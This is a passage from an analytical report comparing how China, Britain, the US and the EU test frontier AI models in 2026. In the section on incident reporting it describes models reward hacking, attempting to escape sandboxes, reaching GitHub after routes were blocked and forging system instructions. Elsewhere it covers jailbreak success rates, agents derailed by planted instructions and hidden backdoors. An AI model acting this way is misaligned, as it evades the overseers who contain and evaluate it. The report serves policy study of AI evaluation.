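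Some people are also both officials and researchers. Xue chaired the body that wrote the 2021 norms on human control, so an "official priority" of that year came partly from one of the experts who later promoted CnAISDA. Zhou runs the laboratory behind a tenth of the papers and chairs TC260's working group on AI safety. Holding such a post does not seem to be enough to set official priorities, however. Zhou's laboratory studies deception and self-replication, but Concordia AI's list of TC260's priorities for 2026 includes neither subject.

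## How industrial policy has affected testing, release and disclosure

China's main policy for AI is to spread it through the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of more than 70% uptake of AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. It sets no numerical targets for testing. The plan does mention evaluation, both to measure what models can do so that developers can improve them and to assess risks in advance, such as hallucinations, algorithmic discrimination and models whose workings nobody can explain.

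In October 2025 the Party leadership included AI Plus in its proposals for the current five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The passage on AI also calls for better laws, rules on use and ethical guidelines. An official could cite either the AI Plus policy or the proposals to justify testing a hospital's chatbot, but would find less support in them for testing whether a model can help make a weapon.

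*Full Stack* (2025), a study by the American think tank RAND, describes the tools of China's industrial policy for AI. Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries. It supports companies with an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups, subsidised computing power, a national network that pools data centres, state-backed laboratories and local pilot zones. RAND's chart of the sector has nine layers, from chips to robots, but none for testing. The chart places Shanghai AI Laboratory under research and BAAI under foundation models. Both also test models, so some testing happens inside institutions that the state supports for other reasons.

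RAND finds that a shortage of advanced chips forces Chinese companies to ration computing power. Testing uses the same chips as training, so the shortage may discourage long tests. This is only an inference from incentives, and a company with few chips might instead test more carefully to avoid wasting them on a product that fails.

### Why officials have favoured open models

Industrial policy and testing conflict most over open models, which the compulsory chatbot test doesn't cover. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes what the state gains from open release, including a larger domestic chip industry and wider use of Chinese technical standards in developing countries. It also says officials may introduce "tiered governance", with stricter treatment for riskier models.

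According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in July 2026 to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source", the day after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In the same speech, he warned about loss of control, his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. But DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that the warning doesn't show that China's leaders share the worries of foreign safety researchers.

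*Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Transpacifica's analysis of a Reuters report, says that the commerce ministry had by then met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. Officials could already block open releases, so Transpacifica infers that they had not been worried enough to do so. Alibaba had kept its top model closed, apparently for business reasons, but an outsider could easily mistake that decision for a government order.

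### Z.ai delays GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Customers could already use the model on Z.ai's servers.

Z.ai's figures show why it was cautious. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. It was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, had scored only 24.4% on ExploitBench.

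Z.ai and its partners also searched real software for flaws and found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities as partners, along with security firms such as Qi An Xin and Venustech. The work had a safety purpose, since software makers can fix flaws they know about, but it also advertised the model. The same score could alarm a regulator and impress a security firm looking for a better tool.

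My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of the vulnerabilities at launch and kept the rest under embargo while it notified the affected projects. About 98% were therefore still secret two weeks before the model, which might find them again, was due to become available for download. That gave defenders little time. Some may have fixed their software by then, but many open-source projects are maintained by volunteers, who can't always respond quickly.

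Z.ai also announced the approximate release date before the extra testing was complete. This suggests the company expected the tests to improve its safeguards, not to determine whether it should release the weights, though a bad enough result might still have changed its plans. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use their most capable hacking models. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, later reported that fairly simple techniques could bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*).

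There is no public sign that a ministry ordered the delay. Z.ai had attended the commerce ministry's meetings, so it may have hoped to show that formal limits were unnecessary. It may equally have feared being blamed if criminals used its model.

### From a public list to state databases

Z.ai launched a public "Security Disclosure Ledger" alongside the model to track the vulnerabilities. It later removed the ledger from its website, where it now says that future findings will appear through state vulnerability databases. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who reported the change, sees it as evidence that companies can disclose findings only as far as the government allows.

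The removal and the new notice are documented, but the reason for them is not. Z.ai claimed that the ledger listed only vulnerabilities that were already public. That is hard to reconcile with the thousands under embargo at launch, unless the ledger gave only totals or the status of the secret ones. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities generally forbid publishing a flaw before a fix exists, or giving unpublished flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker. An official may have told Z.ai to take down the ledger, or the company's lawyers may have decided that keeping it up was too risky.

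Whatever the reason, the change gives the state more control over what the public learns. Officials who run the databases can see which flaws a model has found and when the public hears about them. This information helps them protect Chinese networks, and an intelligence service could also use it to find weaknesses in other countries' software. Software makers can still benefit if Z.ai continues to notify them privately. Independent researchers lose a convenient way to check whether the 2,436 findings are real and serious, which they would need to do before trusting Z.ai's evaluation.

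### Reporting incidents

Under national measures from 2025, Chinese network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but Colville finds no duty to tell the public. If a Chinese company's agents broke into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the government could find out quickly while outside evaluators learned nothing.

Companies do publish some failures voluntarily in their technical papers. Colville's review of papers from 2026 found that all the developers were struggling with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended:

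- DeepSeek disclosed the most. Its model reached GitHub, a website for sharing code, after the developers had blocked other routes. It also tried to forge official system instructions, and brought down internal systems.
- Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its training systems, but did not mention the model's tendency to look outside the test environment for answers.
- MiniMax was candid about reward hacking in mathematics and realistic chatbots. It did not discuss whether its models had tried to leave a sandbox.
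- Alibaba compared its own Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox for answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. Alibaba did not measure how often the attempts succeeded.

None of the papers describes a model breaking out of a properly configured sandbox or harming an outside company. Colville knows of no evidence from independent testers that a model has done either. Researchers have said that Kimi K3 escaped a British test environment, but this contradicts Colville only if that environment was properly configured. In August, an American start-up, Frontier Security, had tested K3 in a sandbox that wrongly allowed access to some websites, and the model immediately accessed GitHub.

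These disclosures are some evidence that commercial pressure does not always keep bad results secret. DeepSeek had little to gain from telling customers that its model had brought down its systems. But companies choose which failures to publish. If a paper mentions no escape, there may have been none, nobody may have looked for one, or someone may have removed the mention from the draft.

### The draft export controls

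On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Twenty-three concern AI. The draft would ban exports of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The main entries below come from Colville and from another law firm's summary, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

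| Technology | Proposed rule | What someone would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| AI that writes malicious code and evades defences | Ban | Success at attacks, escaping sandboxes and self-replication |
| Advanced agents for defence, core government systems or critical infrastructure | Ban | Performance and intended use |
| Models trained on "core data" | Ban | How sensitive the data is |
| AI that finds software vulnerabilities | Licence | Scores on specified benchmarks |
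| Weights, code and designs of large models | Licence | Training compute, number of parameters or leaderboard rank |
| Detectors of AI-generated content | Ban for some that check cross-border data, licence for others | Accuracy, from 95% or 98% |

The cyber ban goes further than TC260's frameworks because the two ministries would attach thresholds and a legal consequence to abilities such as self-replication, which would give companies a reason to test for them. But the ban would apply only to exports. A Chinese company could still build a model that escapes sandboxes and use it within China, so the ban would do more to prevent foreigners from obtaining a weapon than to keep the model under control.

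The entry on large models has three alternative thresholds. The first is 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of training. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model is thought to have reached it and that the largest used about 2 × 10^25. The second is two trillion parameters, which four Chinese models exceed. The third is a global top-ten place in a public ranking.

The first two thresholds produce such different results because many Chinese models use only a small part of their network for each token, or piece of text. A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters in use for each token and *D* is the number of training tokens. By the usual naming convention, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion in use at a time. It would reach the compute threshold of 10^26 only after training on about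 175 trillion tokens. Training on 35 trillion would use about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that threshold, although the model already exceeds the size threshold.

Neither threshold measures how dangerous a model is. Z.ai had no model above two trillion parameters in October, so GLM-5.3 was below both, even though its cyber abilities had worried the company. The model could still qualify through a ranking or the entries on cyber tools.

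ChinaTalk notes that the ministries would count a top-ten ranking for overall performance, usage, training efficiency or "safety performance". A developer could therefore need a licence because its model did unusually well on safety tests. Most such models would probably need one on another measure anyway, but the safety score is used here more to find valuable technology than to reduce harm. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and existing rankings often disagree.

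The commerce ministry gives safety as its reason for planned curbs on AI exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* quotes a spokesperson on the need to "prevent misuse and abuse" and keep AI under human control. State media put more emphasis on keeping valuable knowledge in China. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites analysts who say the additions would protect national security and stop core technologies from leaving the country.

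*China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, an opinion piece in The Indian Express, argues that leverage explains the order's design better than risk does. Solar technology is on the same list, and software that lets different makers' chips work together poses no obvious danger of misuse. The entry on content detectors supports this argument, because Chinese funders treat detecting AI-generated material as safety research, and banning the export of some of the best detectors would make people abroad less safe. Officials might reply that foreigners could study a detector to learn how to evade it, which is a reasonable concern about state security.

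ChinaTalk divides the AI entries into those that mainly protect intellectual property, those that mainly protect state security, and a few in between. It also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security". Officials who accept this may see a single test as serving both industry and security.

### Open releases under the draft

The controls would affect open models less than the headlines suggested. AI technology that is already public, through open release or a research paper, would be exempt. The ministries propose an "automatic licence" for restricted technology that a company wants to release openly. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models on the provider's servers without a licence.

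Colville concludes that officials mainly want to monitor open releases, not obstruct them. The commerce ministry said that companies report an export and then proceed immediately. China's existing automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days. A similar wait for model weights would match the delay Z.ai imposed on itself and, unlike immediate approval, would allow time for a short safety test if officials asked for one.

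The exemption for public technology could also encourage companies to rush releases. ChinaTalk points out that they have an incentive to release large models before the rules become final. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, which makes models run more efficiently. Colville thinks this software might have needed a licence under the final rules. DeepSeek may have planned the date long before, so the timing doesn't show that the draft sped up the release.

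The comment period on the draft ended on 15 November, and Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), both from the first days of December, still describe it as a proposal. However, one part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry, including exports already under way. They must report sales and licences to foreign organisations, as well as deals that put Chinese technology under foreign control. Registration lets the government see who is receiving the technology but does not test whether it is safe.

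### A framework from outside the ministries

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published a framework by Tse and colleagues for managing the risks of frontier open models. It adapts the green, yellow and red zones that Concordia had developed with Shanghai AI Laboratory. Tse and colleagues argue that open models need lower danger thresholds than closed ones, because a developer can't monitor or restrict a model after people download it.

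Testers should judge an open model by the most dangerous version a skilled team could make from it. Before release, they should retrain the model for harm, edit its weights and measure what it can then do. Attackers can undo safety training with a few harmful examples. Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material before training more durable, although a user could still supply the missing information later.

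The threshold depends on four factors: where people use the model, who might cause harm with it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the damage. A model crosses the threshold when the first three together could cause more damage than society can withstand. This makes sense for a service in one country but is harder to apply to open weights, which reach countries with strong and weak defences at once. A cautious developer would presumably have to set the threshold for the country with the weakest defences.

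Developers should also compare a model with what is already available, because releasing it adds little risk if others have released something equally dangerous. This comparison is fair to a single company, but it could make the standard depend on what competitors release, since each release makes the next one look less harmful. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk can accumulate, and recommend regular reviews of the threshold.

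Concordia leaves loss of control out of the framework because it sees no substantial evidence that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. The choice is surprising because much of Concordia's other work concerns loss of control. Developers of open models can't force users to install a correction, as Concordia notes in the framework, so a model that resisted human control would be harder to fix once it was public. Open release may not have increased the risk in practice yet, but it would be better to have a test before it does.

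Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release in their framework. Since Z.ai helped to write the framework, this is partly the company's account of its own conduct. The framework would be more convincing with published results from the tampering tests it recommends. It also serves Z.ai's business by helping the company defend open release to regulators and foreign customers. Still, its standards for developers are more demanding than those in any Chinese rule on open models, and it is the clearest example among these cases of safety being the main purpose.

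### Light tests for release, stricter ones for use

One reading of these events is that the state keeps tests light because it wants to promote industry. Officials set targets for the spread of AI but none for testing it, and open models need no safety test before release. Export controls could have delayed the most capable models, but even these would automatically allow open releases. Z.ai itself decided on its delay and chose its testers.

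On the other reading, wide use of AI gives the state its own reason to demand reliable tests, because a government that wants agents in factories, hospitals and public offices will suffer if those agents leak data or give false answers. The May 2026 policy on agents and CAICT's certificates fit this reading, and officials could extend their testing demands as AI spreads.

The two readings are compatible because they mostly concern different stages. Officials have good reason to test a product that a hospital is about to use, and they are doing more of this testing. They have less commercial reason to test a model before its developer publishes the weights, particularly when open release brings China customers and influence. A model that helps an attacker abroad might not cause Chinese officials any immediate trouble. The main exception is the proposed ban on exporting dangerous cyber tools,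 which would protect China's own infrastructure.

A few cases can't establish how strong these pressures are. They became public because a company announced something or a ministry published a notice. If officials quietly stopped a release, or a company skipped a test to launch sooner, there might be no public record. All these cases date from a few months in 2026 and most centre on Z.ai, so its habits could easily be mistaken for national policy. It is also impossible to observe what Z.ai would have done without AI Plus.

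Support from an industry ministry doesn't necessarily prevent criticism. Zeng Yi, whose institute answers to Beijing's industry office, wrote in a Party newspaper on 30 September that the world must not "prioritise competition over governance". Colville reports that Zeng also told officials that nobody should deploy superintelligence until scientists have confirmed it is safe and controllable. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said his company aims to build superintelligence and AI that improves itself. No Chinese rule now in force clearly requires the company to pass a safety test before releasing the weights of such a system.

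## How Britain, the United States and the European Union arrange the same work

Government testers in Britain and the United States can examine a new AI model before release only if its developer agrees. Neither country has a national law that requires developers to test for severe harms before release, and China doesn't clearly have one either. The European Union has such a law, which also lets officials take a dangerous model off the market.

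### Britain's institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) belongs to the government's science and technology department and said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* gives its American counterpart's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one, which puts the British budget at roughly $80 million. UK AISI chooses its own tests, but it can't demand access to a model, order a developer to fix one or delay a release.

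In February 2025, British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on cyberattacks, weapons and crime. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, but the British government moved from one to the other even though English has separate words for them. The department that runs the institute also tries to attract AI companies to Britain, so testing and industry promotion are housed together, as they are in China.

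The blog post *AI cyber capabilities cross the 32 step attack line* describes two kinds of test that the institute ran in 2026 on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. In the first, the model had to break into systems and retrieve hidden pieces of text, and it succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks. The second was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

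Anthropic had also said that Mythos found thousands of vulnerabilities in real software. The post points out that most of the evidence for this came from the company, whereas a government laboratory measured the 73%. However, the simulation is easier than a real attack because, as UK AISI notes, its practice networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Anthropic still decided who could use Mythos, whatever the institute found.

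### The American centre

The American tester is part of the Commerce Department and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump ordered agencies on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order keeps the government's old definition of AI, according to the Space.com article *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, so the new name doesn't widen what the centre tests.

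OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have all agreed to let the centre evaluate advanced models. An executive order of June 2026 added a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Asia Society stresses that this arrangement is also voluntary and focuses mainly on cyber risk. Developers could therefore refuse to take part, and a model that passed the cyber tests might still deceive its operators or help someone make a pathogen.

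The White House removed Collin Burns as the centre's director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor resigned in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of the parent standards agency took over as acting director. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* adds that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre.

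Critics told AP that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen. China's regulator, CAC, already has that influence because it answers to a Party commission. A larger role for the White House would bring the American centre somewhat closer to that arrangement.

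Private companies help to write the American tests, as they do at CAICT. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed under an agreement with the centre. The questions are realistic, and their answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate; the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dangerous.

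Scale kept the questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them. But Meta, which builds frontier models, has owned nearly half of Scale since 2025. The centre would benefit from having someone with no stake in a developer check the questions, for the same reason that CAICT would.

A bad evaluation result has no automatic consequence in the United States, but the government can act under other laws. Asia Society describes an order under export-control law that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 because adversaries might get round its safeguards. China's proposed ban on exporting dangerous cyber tools would work similarly. The centre also has an agreement with the government's purchasing agency, and NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, says it will support evaluation when federal bodies buy AI. A model that did badly might therefore lose government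 customers.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the threshold in China's draft export controls. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attacks), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

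A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply with the Act. It lists four risks that developers should assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. TC260's frameworks list most of the same dangers, but the European code supports a legal duty, so a company that doesn't sign it must still satisfy the Act by other means.

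The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces these rules. It can ask for documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to fix, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026, so there is very little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them.

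The EU budget pays for the AI Office, and developers pay for the tests that the AI Act requires. The European Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but many are lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office has other work, including helping European companies adopt AI. That year the office also offered outside contractors about €9 million to help evaluate severe risks. The EU has stronger powers than Britain, but it probably has fewer people who can test a frontier model.

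The EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that put models on the European market, and it does not exempt the most powerful open models. The largest released Chinese models are thought to be at about twice the Act's threshold for that category. EU law may therefore impose the clearest legal duty on a Chinese developer to test an open model for weapons knowledge or loss of control. A developer with no European business might ignore that duty, and the European Commission could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

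### Company teams and outside evaluators

Most testing of Western frontier models takes place inside the companies that build them. Their safety teams can study a model during training, with its safeguards switched off and with as much computing power as the company will spare. But the teams' salaries and careers depend on a company that wants to release the model.

METR, an American non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, is more independent. It relies mainly on donations from Western philanthropy, a source of funding that Chinese researchers lack. It does not charge developers for evaluations, though some have given it free access and computing credits. But METR can examine an unreleased model only on terms the developer accepts.

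In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could see models that a company uses internally and never releases, which even China's compulsory filing doesn't cover. But a company can withdraw a pledge more easily than it can escape a law, and the value of these pledges will also depend on details such as whether the evaluators may publish a bad result without the company's permission.

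Later that month Trump and six technology companies, including both of those, signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The administration has not specified how it will monitor compliance, according to *CAISSI Stops Publishing Research Amid Leadership Vacuum and White House Oversight Shift*, an automated news summary from Head Topics. The accord resembles the AI Safety Commitments that CAICT drafted, and no official is known to check compliance with those commitments.

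### The systems side by side

| | Britain | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The government, roughly $80 million a year for the institute | The government, $10 million a year for the centre | The EU budget for the AI Office, developers for required tests | Ministries, research funders, local governments and companies |
| Who chooses the tests | The institute | The centre, with security agencies for classified cyber tests | Developers, within the Act and code; the AI Office can add its own | TC260 for chatbots, CAICT for certificates, laboratories for most frontier risks |
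| Access before release | By agreement | By agreement, for up to 30 days under the 2026 order | Notification is compulsory; officials can request access to investigate | Compulsory filing for public chatbots, no known requirement for open weights |
| After a bad result | The institute can only advise | The centre can only advise; other agencies can use export or purchasing rules | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, and fines | CAC can refuse a filing; a bad frontier result has no automatic consequence |
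| What the public sees | Many results, with sensitive details removed | Several reports on Chinese models; publication largely stopped in 2026 | Summaries from developers where the code calls for them | A list of filed services, CAICT's mostly anonymous totals, some laboratory papers |

The table leaves out company testing, and including it makes China's position on publication look worse. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), citing Reuters, says the firm found published safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6%. Results were available by launch for nine of the 857 releases, about 1%.

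SemiAnalysis counted only results that a reader could link to a specific version, and did not credit a small variant with the results of its main model. This lowers the percentage for companies that release models in many sizes. The firm also warns that companies may have run tests without publishing the results. The same count for American and European companies would be useful, since some of them also release many small variants.

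In the United States, too, disclosure of AI incidents depends largely on the companies' goodwill. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that no comprehensive federal rule guarantees that the public will hear about a serious incident. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several in 2026 anyway.

### American tests of Chinese models

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. The centre's first such report came out on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them public and some built by the centre with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main findings:

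- On software and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted to derail them.
- With a common technique for bypassing safeguards, that model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
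- DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.

CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but CAISI found it only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1.

CAISI explained its method more fully in its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI, 2026). The table lists six of the benchmarks.

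| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset |
| Moving software to another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Expert science (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

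To combine such results, CAISI used a statistical model from school examinations. The method gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 multiplies the odds by about 14 (10^(460/400)), so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

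The centre then looked at when American models had reached DeepSeek's score, and concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind. In its own report, DeepSeek had suggested a lag of about two months.

### Objections to the American tests

The eight-month figure depends heavily on which tasks count. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight. DeepSeek roughly matched Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics but was well behind in the other three, so giving science more weight would show a shorter lag. But CAISI committed to the benchmarks before it saw the results, while DeepSeek chose which results to put in its own report and had an obvious reason to choose flattering ones.

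PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, so DeepSeek can't have trained on it, but DeepSeek's engineers can't check whether it is fair either. CAICT's secret questions raise the same difficulty. CAISI did reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a mistake in setting up the model is unlikely to explain the gap.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the first report in openly partisan terms, saying it showed that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". His department also administers export controls against Chinese companies, which is a good reason to read its summaries carefully. But the centre has also published results that didn't suit this message. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, the reverse of its 2025 finding on cost.

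Like China's compulsory chatbot test, the American test for Party narratives checks what a model says about politics against a list of statements that officials consider harmful. A model trained to give the answers CAC wants on Taiwan or Tiananmen would do badly on the American test, and one that did well might not get through China's filing process. American customers may still want to know whether a model they use is censored.

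The findings on weak safeguards are better supported, because Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests with hidden attacks also found Chinese models easier to trick than Claude and Gemini. DeepSeek did better in the broader ForesightSafety ranking.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the British and American testers examined Kimi K3 together. They published their results a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before the planned release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests:

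| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | Not given in the text | 0 | 20 on average |

The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi's safeguards stayed on but didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The test therefore compares the models' abilities fairly, though the American models would be more likely to refuse an ordinary customer.

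Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which is the most worrying result and one that averages obscure. Because the model is open, anyone can copy it and keep trying. If its true success rate were 10%, an attacker who ran it 20 times would have about an 88% chance of at least one complete success (1 − 0.9^20). However, ten attempts are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the simulated network was weakly defended.

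The report came out after officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. It may have gone ahead because Britain was a partner, or because the administration was more willing to publish tests of a Chinese model than of an American one, but one report isn't enough to tell.

### The Chinese reply

In September 2026, Wang Lihong of CAC accused unnamed countries of using their influence over public opinion to produce misleading test reports on AI models and "maliciously discredit" other countries' technology. Global Times, which reported her remarks, did not identify any of the test reports or give an example of an incorrect figure. She was probably referring to the American evaluations of DeepSeek.

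Her charge is fair when applied to Lutnick's comments and perhaps to the choice of some subjects, but weaker when applied to the scores. The joint test gave GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, which measures how well models turn flaws into attacks, and Z.ai's own announcements give 24.4%. The British institute also found a shorter lag in cyber skills than the Americans had found overall. If the two governments had been working together to discredit China, they would presumably have agreed on a figure. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports the institute's conclusion, from 70 tests, that recent open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, but he is quoting the institute.

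Chinese testers have less access to American models than American testers have to Chinese ones. Americans can download DeepSeek's weights and test them without permission, while Shanghai AI Laboratory can use Claude only as a customer does, with the safeguards on. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers ask for more access so that they can assess safety properly, and that Washington can easily see these requests as attempts to get sensitive technology.

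### How Washington uses the results

American politicians use evaluations to argue for trade measures. In a November report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares them to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which was cheap and spread widely before Congress paid to remove it. The committee also finds that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is possible because hidden backdoors are hard to find, but a reader who accepts it can discount any reassuring test of a Chinese model. The same argument would apply to an American model with a backdoor.

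The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, covering weaknesses such as hijacked agents. Huxiu's *美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全* (2026) carries a Chinese translation of the report, and the Chinese editors' introduction says that such "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby for suppressing China. A quick assessment would help companies that are about to install a model, but it would leave little time for careful work. The Kimi K3 test took about a week, and its authors still called it preliminary.

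The measured gap also matters in the argument over slowing AI down. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. She argues that fear of losing a race shapes the debate more than benchmarks do. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports estimates of the lead in late 2026 ranging from three to nine months. The estimates differ partly because they come from different dates and models, and both opponents and supporters of a slowdown can cite one that suits them.

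### What the two governments have agreed on testing

The United States and China held one round of official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. They agreed to start a new dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese announcement gave no agenda, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue's aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

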